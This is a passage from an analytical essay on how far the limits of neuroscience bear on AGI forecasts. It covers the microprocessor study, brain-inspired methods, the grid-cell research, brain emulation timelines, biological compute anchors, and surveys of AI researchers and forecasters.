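One way to find out how little neuroscientists understand is to try their methods on something whose workings are already known. Jonas and Kording did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) with the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in the Apple I computer and, in an almost identical version, in Atari's game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors, or tiny electrical switches. A simulation built from the map could record the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

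Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three kinds of behaviour. They then applied standard methods from neuroscience.

First they removed transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist studies brain damage, and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. Each of these does some small job, such as part of an addition, that only those games happened to need while starting up, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong was specific to that game.

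They also looked for transistors that responded to particular things on the screen, as some neurons respond to particular sights. The activity of a few varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel, but the ones they examined had no direct role in setting it. Averaging the activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation and revealed little about it. A statistical method for inferring how regions influence one another correctly identified some connections but missed others. Another method, which summarises the activity of all the transistors as a few underlying patterns, did identify the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

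None of this showed what an electrical engineering student learns, that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on a few stored numbers and repeats the cycle. Jonas and Kording conclude that even unlimited data would not be enough to understand the brain with these methods. The brain should also be harder to analyse than the chip, because it has hundreds of types of neuron while the chip has one type of transistor, and because researchers have no textbook answer to check their conclusions against.

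The experiment was somewhat unfair to neuroscience. Jonas and Kording admit that damaging the chip might have been more informative if they could have made it repeat a single operation, and neuroscientists often design tasks to isolate one function. Neuroscientists also often test a specific prediction, as in the experiments on feeding in flies, instead of searching large amounts of data for patterns. The study is still a good reason to doubt that larger recordings and complete connectomes will explain the brain by themselves, but it does not show that the brain is beyond explanation.

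But the same wiring map that explained so little about the chip was enough to simulate it perfectly, and Jonas and Kording point out that their study would have been impossible without that map. The people who wrote the simulator also knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, and nobody knows this nearly so well for neurons. The experiment therefore supports the critics' claim that neuroscience explains little, but it undermines the inference that a brain can't be copied until it is understood, because simulating the chip required knowing how its parts work, not how the whole chip works.

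### What AI and neuroscience have given each other

A middle route between copying the brain and ignoring it is to borrow a few of its principles. The best-known success is the convolutional network. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the visual field, and others that respond to such an edge anywhere in a wider area. In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers of units modelled on these two kinds of cell. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten digits.

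A convolutional network uses the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. A unit connected to every pixel of a colour image 224 pixels square needs 150,528 weights. A unit that looks at a patch three pixels square needs only 27, and the network can reuse them everywhere, so it doesn't have to learn to detect edges separately in each part of the picture. Engineers took the principle of looking for the same features everywhere from the brain, but the brain has no known way to copy the strength of one synapse to thousands of others, so they used a different mechanism.

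Ideas have also gone the other way. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a method of reinforcement learning, partly inspired by experiments on animals, in which a system keeps an estimate V of how much reward is still to come. At each step it calculates a prediction error,

δ = reward received + V(new situation) − V(old situation)

and adjusts its estimate for the old situation in proportion to δ. (This leaves out a small discount for delayed rewards.) Suppose a light always comes before a drop of juice worth 1. Once the animal has learned this, the light raises V from 0 to 1, so δ is 1 when the light comes on. When the juice arrives, δ is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to arrive, δ is −1.

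Wolfram Schultz's recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys showed the same pattern. The neurons fired when the monkeys received unexpected juice. After training, they fired at the signal that predicted the juice instead, and their firing fell below its normal rate if the juice did not come. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that the neurons encode a prediction error. A method designed to make machines learn thus provided an explanation of part of the brain, the reverse of the order that the hidden premise requires.

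*On the need for abstract, deep reinforcement learning models in neuroscience* describes a later example. Researchers used rewards to train neural networks on economic choices that monkeys had made in an earlier study. Some of the artificial units came to represent the value of an option, as neurons in the monkeys' brains had seemed to. The model also predicted that these representations help the brain learn the task even where they aren't needed to perform it.

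### Copying the learner, not what it learned

Byrnes thinks the brain still has something much more important to offer, which is its learning algorithm. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he distinguishes this algorithm from what the brain has learned. An adult's brain stores a language, a profession and the layout of a city in a vast number of connections. To build a mind, an engineer would need the rules by which the connections change, the rules by which they produce behaviour, the large-scale wiring and some settings, such as how fast each region learns. She would not need to decipher what an adult's connections store, because the machine could acquire its own knowledge.

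How much this simplifies the task depends on how much of the brain works this way. Byrnes hypothesises that more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are no more useful than random ones until it has learned something. This part includes the cortex and striatum, which together make up about 80 per cent of the brain, and the cerebellum, about 10 per cent. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth. He isn't sure whether most neuroscientists would agree.

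Many newborn animals can see, move and feed almost at once, which seems to be a problem for the hypothesis. Byrnes answers that the brainstem has its own circuits for vision and movement. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to one that makes them run. Older infants are poor evidence against the hypothesis because they have had time to learn; by three months, a baby has been awake for about four million seconds.

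Even if Byrnes is right about newborns, learning from scratch would not by itself make the algorithm easy to find. He says his definition would still apply if the cortex contained 50,000 different learning algorithms, but then an engineer might have to discover them all. His case therefore also requires that the cortex run roughly the same algorithm everywhere. He admits that opinions differ on this, but defends it partly by pointing out that the simpler three-layered cortex shades into the six-layered kind, which would be odd if the two worked in unrelated ways.

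The innate part of the brain also matters, because a learner needs a goal. Byrnes imagines a bird born able to recognise a good song but not to sing one. It can learn by trial and error only because the innate part of its brain evaluates its attempts. Engineers would have to supply some kind of evaluator, though not necessarily a human one.

The Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it’s Dangerous* (2025), a podcast interview with Byrnes, discusses why this might be the most plausible route to AGI. The route affects premise (3), the claim that there is no credible route apart from present machine learning and brain simulation. A machine built this way would learn, but it might be very different from an LLM, and building it wouldn't require scanning a brain. A critic who defines machine learning narrowly, so that premise (1) covers only today's methods, must therefore address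 this route in premise (3). The critic can fairly reply that nobody has found the algorithm. Byrnes's argument gives some reason to think that finding it is a much smaller step than explaining the whole brain.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues for relying on computing power over built-in human knowledge, which seems at first to count against borrowing anything from the brain. His evidence comes from 70 years of AI research. Chess programs that searched enormous numbers of positions overtook programs designed around how people understand the game, and much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thinks researchers find the lesson bitter because their own insights help at first but later hinder progress.

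Computers improve exponentially, so an early advantage does not last. Suppose that building in expert knowledge makes a program perform as well as a rival with ten times the computing power, but that the program cannot improve with more power. If the power available doubles every two years, the rival catches up in less than seven years.

Kassan recounts the history of Cyc, which fits the pattern. From 1984 its staff typed in common-sense facts by hand, and its leader, Douglas Lenat, predicted that Cyc would have knowledge of human breadth and depth by 2001. A former senior colleague said in 1995 that people generally regarded it as a failure. LLMs later learned much of this common sense from text.

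Convolution proved partly dispensable. In 2020, researchers at Google tested a network that divides a picture into squares, with almost no built-in assumption that a pattern looks the same wherever it appears. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million. Building in knowledge borrowed from the visual cortex had reduced the amount of data needed, but with enough data the network could do without it.

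However, Sutton objects to building in what people have discovered. He wants researchers to build in only methods that let a system make its own discoveries. This is close to Byrnes's distinction between a learning algorithm and the content it learns, and both views allow a learning rule taken from the brain. Sutton's essay also does not establish that present methods are general enough. More computing power helps only if someone has found a method that can use it. Finding one has usually required an idea, and researchers who follow Sutton's lesson could still need to get that idea from neuroscience.

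### The case for borrowing more

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on an August 2025 workshop, argues that AI has taken too little from the brain. Living things learn over seconds, hours and years, and through evolution over millennia, while an LLM's weights change only in training. People also consolidate new memories during sleep with little damage to old ones, and brains use very little energy. Fellous and colleagues want AI researchers to study how brains do these things and to imitate the layered control of movement, in which the spinal cord reacts within milliseconds while the cortex makes long-term plans.

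These are sensible places to look, because brains have these abilities and present systems lack them or manage them badly. A working example proves that a solution exists, but not that engineers must use the same one.

Fellous and colleagues go further, hypothesising that a generally intelligent system has to be embodied, meaning that it senses and acts on a real or simulated environment and gets feedback from it. They argue that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. This is weak evidence, because those examples are also all made of living cells and descended from other animals, and few people would call those features necessary for intelligence. Their better argument is that an agent that acts can find out what its actions cause, which is hard to learn from a fixed collection of text. Simulated worlds might provide this experience too.

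In 2023 Anthony Zador and other neuroscientists and AI researchers proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to cope with its surroundings as well as a real one does. They reasoned that animals evolved perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years and language appeared only recently, so the older abilities may be harder to build and may be the foundation for the rest. The order of evolution is an uncertain guide for engineers, though, since LLMs became good at language before robots could reliably clear a table. The test would be useful even if the reasoning is wrong, because it measures abilities that most tests of LLMs leave out.

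Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording (a co-author of the microprocessor study) proposed in 2016 that the brain, like an artificial network, learns by reducing some measure of error or cost. They suggested that it uses many such measures, which differ between regions and change as a child grows up. An infant might first learn to attend to faces, for instance, and then use what it sees to learn about people's intentions. If they are right, AI researchers need to know what the brain trains itself to do at each stage, as well as how its synapses change. That is a more manageable question than how the brain works in general, but it is still largely unanswered.

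### Networks that only look like brains

Some researchers take similarities between trained networks and brains as a sign that the two work alike. *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex* mentions proposals to understand the areas of the visual cortex by analogy with the layers of a deep network. The history of research on grid cells shows how such comparisons can mislead.

A grid cell is a neuron that fires when an animal is at any of several places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. These cells seem to help with path integration, which is tracking your position from your own movements, as when you cross a dark room. In 2018 two groups reported that networks trained to do this had developed units that looked like grid cells. This suggested that the task explains why grid cells exist, and that brains and networks solve it in the same way.

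Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks of many different designs on path integration. Most learned to track their position to within 10 centimetres in a simulated box 2.2 metres wide, but few developed even one unit that passed a lenient test for grid-like firing.

The programmers had, in effect, built the grid cells in through their choice of how the network had to report its position. No grid cells appeared if it gave coordinates, or if each output unit was active around one spot and gradually less so further away. They did appear when each output unit was also suppressed in a ring around its spot, but only for a narrow range of settings, and the corresponding cells in the brain don't behave this way. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the output units more realistic, by giving them active areas of different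 sizes and often several each, the networks tracked position equally well but the grids disappeared.

The argument continued, and Dorrell and Whittington (2026) count four successive rebuttals in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* They conclude that researchers now largely agree on why the brain has grid cells. A system tends to develop them if it has to do path integration, represent many positions accurately with few neurons, and respect biological limits, such as that firing rates cannot be negative. Two models with these requirements produce several sets of grid cells with different spacings, as real brains do. Trained networks helped researchers reach this answer because they could vary the conditions quickly and see what changed.

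Despite this similarity, Dorrell and Whittington say that the brain and ordinary recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, seem to use fundamentally different mechanisms. In these networks, units whose activity forms stripes across the floor seem to do the path integration, and the network can work without its grid cells. In mice, a genetic change that disrupted grid cells but spared other cells that respond to location made the animals worse at path integration.

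A network can therefore closely match a brain recording while performing the task differently from the brain, so brain-like activity is poor evidence that a system is approaching human intelligence. But the thousands of networks that tracked their position without grid cells are also evidence against the premise behind Kassan's inference. They performed the same task as a brain circuit without using its solution, and the people who trained them did not need to know that solution.

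## How the limits of neuroscience enter forecasts of AGI

Knowledge of the brain can affect a forecast of AGI in three ways. First, an emulated brain might itself be the first AGI, so a forecaster has to guess when someone will build one. Second, the brain is the only agreed example of general intelligence, so it gives forecasters some idea of how much computing power general intelligence takes. Third, AI developers might get stuck until neuroscientists discover something the developers need. Critics who infer a distant date from the state of neuroscience often fail to distinguish between these, although the same gap in knowledge can matter a great deal for one and hardly at all for another.

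### When someone might emulate a human brain

Maximilian Schons, writing for Asimov Press in 2026, expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly brain or a similarly small one within three to eight years. He guesses that, if this works, the first convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher and that the mouse emulation could take ten more years. The human one could take 20 to 50 more, which would delay it to as late as the late 2090s. He means a generic human brain assembled from data on many people, which would be enough for AGI.

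The early end of Schons's range depends on researchers inferring much of the brain's activity from the structure and chemistry of dead brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the rate at which researchers can collect data from living neurons rose about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025. According to Schons, the best current recordings sample a million neurons about 20 times a second. Following every neuron in a mouse's brain would take roughly another 700-fold increase, which at the same pace would arrive in about 2049. A human brain would need a further increase of about 1,200-fold, which would take until about 2075 even if light could reach the deeper tissue. Schons's dates are earlier because he expects inference to replace much of this recording. He calls that approach speculative, so anyone who doubts it should expect a date later in his range.

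He also doubts that AI will speed up the work much, because many steps involve handling tissue and have to happen in order. If the project would take 20 years without AI, with 12 spent on tissue and animals and eight on work that AI could do ten times as fast, using AI would shorten it only to 12.8 years.

Neuroscientists in general are far more cautious. In 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 of them, most of whom had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference (*What are memories made of?*, 2025). The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of an emulated roundworm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. The median forecast for a human was a 10 per cent chance by 2075 and a 90 per cent chance by 2200. If Schons is right, a fly will be emulated at least a decade before the median date for a roundworm.

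The date of 2125 is approximate, because respondents had to choose from a list on which 2095 was followed by 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". Someone whose best guess was 2110 had to round it by 15 years. Only 7 per cent of the conference group and 12 per cent of a smaller group of memory specialists replied. The question also asked about something more demanding than AGI, since the emulation had to behave indistinguishably from the particular brain it copied. Even so, only about one in ten respondents gave human emulation less than a 10 per cent chance of ever happening.

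Sarma and colleagues credit the 2008 roadmap with a third date, a 50 per cent chance of human emulation by 2064. But that figure comes from a later paper, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), by Sandberg, who co-wrote the roadmap. The roadmap, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, concluded more loosely that human emulation "should be possible before mid-century" if models at the level of ion channels and membrane voltages are enough.

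Sandberg's Monte Carlo model drew random values for everything uncertain, calculated when emulation would arrive, and repeated this 100,000 times. Each run drew a level of detail, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future course for the price of computing, a date within 30 years for the start of serious scanning research, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would then take. Emulation arrived once the computer, the scanner and the knowledge needed to turn a scan into a working model were all ready. Requiring all three can greatly lower the chance of emulation by a given year. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of being ready by then, the chance of all three would be 12.5 per cent.

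A quarter of the successful runs reached emulation before 2053, half before 2064 and three-quarters before 2080. These figures exclude the fifth of all runs in which computers never became powerful enough. Including those runs moves the median to about 2070. With an older set of data on computing prices, the median among successful runs was 2059, but 51 per cent of runs never succeeded, so the chance of emulation stayed below 50 per cent however late the date. The model also assumes that brains are computable and that someone can learn to interpret the scans. Sandberg advises taking the predictions with "a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses.

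Sandberg's runs show how neuroscience could delay emulation. Neuroscience was the last of the three to be ready in 35 per cent of the successful runs with the newer data and 51 per cent with the older. Sandberg notes that in such cases the breakthrough could come suddenly, after outsiders had seen no progress for a long time. By then computers might be fast enough to run many copies of an emulation at once.

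Few people who think about both routes expect emulation to come first. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 researchers and forecasters how likely it was that a computer system would have subjective experience by various dates. The median estimates were 20 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2050. These are forecasts of machine consciousness, not of AGI or emulation. But the respondents thought the first conscious system would most likely come from machine learning, even though they considered brain simulations the most likely to be capable of experience in principle. Some expected AGI to come before conscious machines partly because emulation would take so long. The survey probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously, which makes the respondents' doubts about the speed of emulation more telling.

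The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* finds "essentially no overlap" between the expected dates for emulation and AGI. It suggests that human brain emulation might follow AGI by several years, because an AGI could do the analysis quickly but would still have to wait for technicians to prepare, slice and scan brains.

### What emulation adds to the chance of AGI

In an invented example, machine learning has a 60 per cent chance of producing AGI by a certain year and emulation has a 3 per cent chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.97 = 0.388, so the chance of AGI is 61.2 per cent.

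If someone proved that emulation is impossible, the chance of AGI would fall from 61.2 to 60 per cent. If machine learning were the impossible route instead, the chance would fall to 3 per cent, and AGI would depend entirely on neuroscience. A discovery that doubled the chance of emulation would then raise the chance of AGI from 3 to 6 per cent. In the original example, the same discovery would raise it only from 61.2 to 62.4 per cent.

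Assuming independence is unrealistic, since good AI would help with emulation, but the assumption hardly affects the total. The total would be 60 per cent if emulation could succeed only where machine learning had already succeeded, and 63 per cent if the two could never both succeed. Emulation can therefore add at most three percentage points, however the two are connected.

Premise (2), that brain simulation lacks a theory of what to simulate, therefore has a large effect on the date only for someone who already accepts premise (1). Someone who gives machine learning a 10 per cent chance and emulation 3 per cent arrives at a total of 12.7 per cent, about a fifth of which comes from emulation. The premise also matters more for distant dates. The median neuroscientist in the survey gives emulation a 50 per cent chance by 2125, which would raise the total from 60 to 80 per cent if machine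 learning were still at 60 per cent.

### The brain as a measure of computing power

Forecasters have also used the brain to estimate how powerful a computer AGI needs. The roadmap lists about a dozen earlier estimates of the brain's processing power, which range from about 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations a second. The highest assumes that the brain computes with structures inside its cells called microtubules. The roboticist Hans Moravec got about 10¹⁴ by working out how much computing a program needs to detect edges and movement as the retina does, then scaling that up to the size of the brain.

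The most thorough attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of his methods starts from the synapses. If a brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and each receives a spike between once a second and once every ten seconds on average, then 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second. Allowing between one and 100 operations for each gives

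10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Another method uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit on its computation. Erasing a bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and that there was less than a 10 per cent chance of needing more than 10²¹. The much higher figures for some emulations are consistent with this, because an emulation has to reproduce how the brain does its tasks, while Carlsmith asked what it takes to do them by any means.

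He also assumed that someone has the right software. With that software, one H100 chip would already be fast enough for a human-level mind, by his central estimate.

His colleague Ajeya Cotra wanted a date, so she had to estimate the computation needed to produce the software by training. Her draft report of 2020, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, concerns "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. That is close to the economic definition of AGI. She compared several quantities taken from biology:

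- **A lifetime.** A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the 10⁹ seconds of a childhood and early adulthood uses 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra thought machines would learn less efficiently, so she raised this about a thousandfold, and still gave it only 5 per cent of the weight.
- **Evolution.** If the nervous systems of all the animals alive at one time perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s, and evolution took 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP. This got 10 per cent.
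- **The genome.** A network might need about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, which would make it small but perhaps slow to train. This also got 10 per cent.
- **A brain-sized network.** Here she estimated the training from how much data existing networks of different sizes had needed. The result depends on how long the network has to act before it finds out whether it did well. If that takes 1,000 times longer, so does the training. Cotra used three versions, with a combined weight of 65 per cent.

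She assigned the remaining 10 per cent probability to the possibility that all of these estimates were too low. She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, methods would become more efficient and budgets would grow, and arrived at a median of about 2050.

Neuroscience enters this calculation mainly through the figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, that better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that after 2025 spending on the largest projects would double every two years. Together these trends multiply the effective computation available to developers by about 2.5 a year. If the brain's true figure were ten times higher, AGI would therefore arrive less than three years later. If it were a million times higher, at Carlsmith's 10²¹, AGI would arrive about 15 years later.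 The delay would be longer once budgets stopped growing. On this method, even very large uncertainty about the brain's computing power produces only moderate uncertainty about the date.

### Yudkowsky's objection, and what happened next

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, replied in 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computers use computation in such different ways that equating them can't help you predict a date unless you already know how the AI will work. To show how arbitrary the comparison is, he likened it to predicting that AGI will arrive when computers use 20 watts, about as much power as the brain. He also thought Cotra's median was too late, and objected that she was estimating what the methods of 2020 would need when those methods would probably be replaced long before 2050.

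His main historical example is Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would match the human brain by 2010. The hardware arrived early, but nobody knew what program to run on it. According to the roadmap, a machine at Los Alamos reached 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, well above Moravec's later estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second for the brain.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered that he used the biological figures more to set rough limits on the date of AGI than to pick one. This use is reasonable, because if a plausible anchor implies that AGI will be affordable within a few decades, it is harder to be confident that AGI is centuries away. AGI could still be that distant if it requires a missing idea that more computing power does not help anyone find.

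In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had decided that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world. No discovery about neurons prompted the change. Her growth rates also look low now. Caviola and Saad's report cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the computation used in training has been growing 4.6-fold a year and the efficiency of methods threefold. Combined, that is almost 14-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. At that pace, the delay from a brain a million times as powerful would shrink from 15 years to about five, though budgets can't keep growing so fast for long.

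Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error but less clearly right about the reason, because the dominant method of 2020, training large networks to predict text, is still central to the field, though researchers have added a great deal to it. The raw lifetime figure has held up worst. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, some 20 times what a human brain uses by adulthood on Cotra's figures, and GPT-4 was not an AGI. Cotra expected the raw figure to be too low when she raised it and gave it so little weight.

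### If AI needs a discovery about the brain

The strongest reason for the limits of neuroscience to push back a forecast of AGI is that progress in machine learning might depend on neuroscience. For example, AI might be unable to learn continually until someone discovers how brains do it. A forecaster has to estimate both how likely this dependence is and how long the discovery would take.

The 60 per cent in the earlier example could conceal a calculation like this one. With probability 0.8 machine learning needs nothing further from neuroscience, and then has a 70 per cent chance of reaching AGI by the chosen year. With probability 0.2 it needs a discovery about the brain, and the chance is only 20 per cent:

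0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

If neuroscience then came to a halt, the second term would vanish and the total would fall by four points, to 56 per cent. If the forecaster instead became certain that the discovery was necessary, the total would fall by 40 points, to 20 per cent. A critic who wants to push the date back would therefore do better to argue that AI developers need to understand the brain than to stress how little anyone knows about it. The history of AI gives limited support for that argument, since reinforcement learning helped to explain dopamine, rather than dopamine research helping to produce reinforcement learning.

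The necessary discovery would probably also be much smaller than the ones emulation requires. Developers looking for a way for AI systems to learn without forgetting might need one rule for how synapses change rather than a human connectome. The 2125 date is therefore a poor guide to the length of this kind of delay.

There is no good guide to how long AGI will take. To estimate how long a scientific problem will take, you compare it with similar problems, but you can tell which problems are similar only after you have learned a good deal about how to solve it. Sandberg makes this point about interpreting brain scans, and it applies to AGI too.

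### What AI researchers believe

Sceptics most often quote the survey result mentioned earlier, in which 76 per cent of 475 researchers called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling would produce AGI. A panel of 24 researchers from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and surveyed the society's wider community (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). About 67 per cent of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025).

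The question was about scaling up "current AI approaches", a broader category than the LLMs mentioned in some press reports. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that more than 60 per cent of respondents thought symbolic methods, in which programs apply explicit rules, would have an important role in any system that reasons like a person. Many of them therefore apparently expect what is missing to come from computer science, so the 76 per cent is not evidence that progress in AI depends on advances in neuroscience.

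Nor is it a forecast. Imagine a researcher who thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that scaling alone will produce AGI by 2040. She would answer "unlikely" or "very unlikely". If she also thinks that, should scaling fail, there is an even chance of somebody finding what is missing and making it work by 2040, her total is

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.575

and she considers AGI by 2040 more likely than not. New ideas can spread quickly in a field with this much money. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, in 2017, and OpenAI had built GPT-3 with it by 2020. A researcher who expects the next such idea to take 50 years can give the same answer to the AAAI question.

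The dates that researchers give in surveys depend heavily on how the question is worded. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. This was still the most recent large survey when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026. The median estimate was 2047 among respondents asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 among those asked the same about every occupation.

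An occupation is made of tasks, so the date for automating every occupation should not be later than the date for automating every task, yet it is 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that automating all labour also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but respondents were told in both questions to ignore adoption and consider only what was feasible. A better explanation is that respondents can picture specific occupations, such as surgeon or plumber, but find "every task" too abstract to imagine. Quoting only one of these dates leaves out most of the uncertainty.

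The Forecasting Research Institute published newer figures in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It surveyed a panel of experts, along with "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier prediction contests. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a system to outdo a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens by then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

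As with Sandberg's date of 2064, it is easy to overlook that the forecast is conditional. An expert who gives AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, and a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives this century, thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, predict much earlier dates. Its question on the "first general AI system" includes a physical test, assembling a complicated model car, that the "weakly general" version leaves out.

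| Forecast | What machines must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | Outdo top professionals in all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
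| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass a set of tests on a computer | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass harder tests, one of them physical | October 2032 |

### The fastest forecasts

Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including the leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years of early 2026. Company leaders see unreleased models, but they also benefit when investors believe them.

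The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI systems overtake the best human programmers in 2027 and then speed up AI research until they far exceed people at everything. Kokotajlo's own median forecast at the time was 2028, and by the end of 2025 he had moved it to around 2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's time horizon at four to four and a half months.

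The brain plays almost no part in this method. The group extrapolates the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, estimates when AI will be able to do the programming in AI research, and then works out how much faster that research will go. The forecast doesn't depend on progress in neuroscience, so an argument that human brain emulation is a century away doesn't weaken it. A critic can argue instead that success at programming will not carry over to research or to other work, or that the research will run into a problem that only neuroscience can solve.

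Someone can also doubt that LLMs themselves will become AGI and still expect AGI early. In this scenario, LLMs only have to become good enough at AI research to help find the better design that the AAAI respondents think is missing.

### How past predictions have turned out

No forecast of AGI has been confirmed yet, so Sarma and colleagues complain that nobody can check which methods are reliable. But forecasters have made many smaller predictions whose target dates have passed.

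In 2016, respondents to the first survey in the AI Impacts series expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026 and to drive lorries better than people by 2027. LLMs could write the essays by about 2023. Driverless lorries began carrying goods commercially in Texas in 2025, but only on a few routes, so the second prediction may prove too early. The predicted date for machines that could do every task stayed at about 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT.

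Superforecasters did worse on mathematics. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, they gave AI an average 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

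The AI Futures Project has erred in the other direction, toward optimism. When it checked *AI 2027* against events in early 2026, it found that the measurable quantities had moved at roughly two-thirds of the predicted pace. Optimistic forecasts about AI have been much further off in the past. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

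Predictions about emulation have mostly been too early. In 2009 Markram set a target of simulating a human brain within ten years, but he did not meet it. The roadmap's more optimistic projection implied that by about 2022 a project with $1 billion could buy 10²² FLOP/s, enough for an emulation at the level of ion channels. The fastest supercomputers that year reached about one ten-thousandth of that speed. The roadmap's more cautious projection, based on ordinary computers, put the same milestone at about 2049 and could still be right.

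A forecaster could reasonably respond by moving the experts' dates for AI earlier and the enthusiasts' dates for emulation later, which would widen the gap between the two sets of dates. It is less clear how far to move the dates for AI, because the experts' worst recent mistakes were about mathematics and other tests that a computer can mark, where reinforcement learning works best. The institute's definition of AGI also covers work such as running a school or defending a client in court, and nobody yet knows whether the experts are underestimating progress there too.
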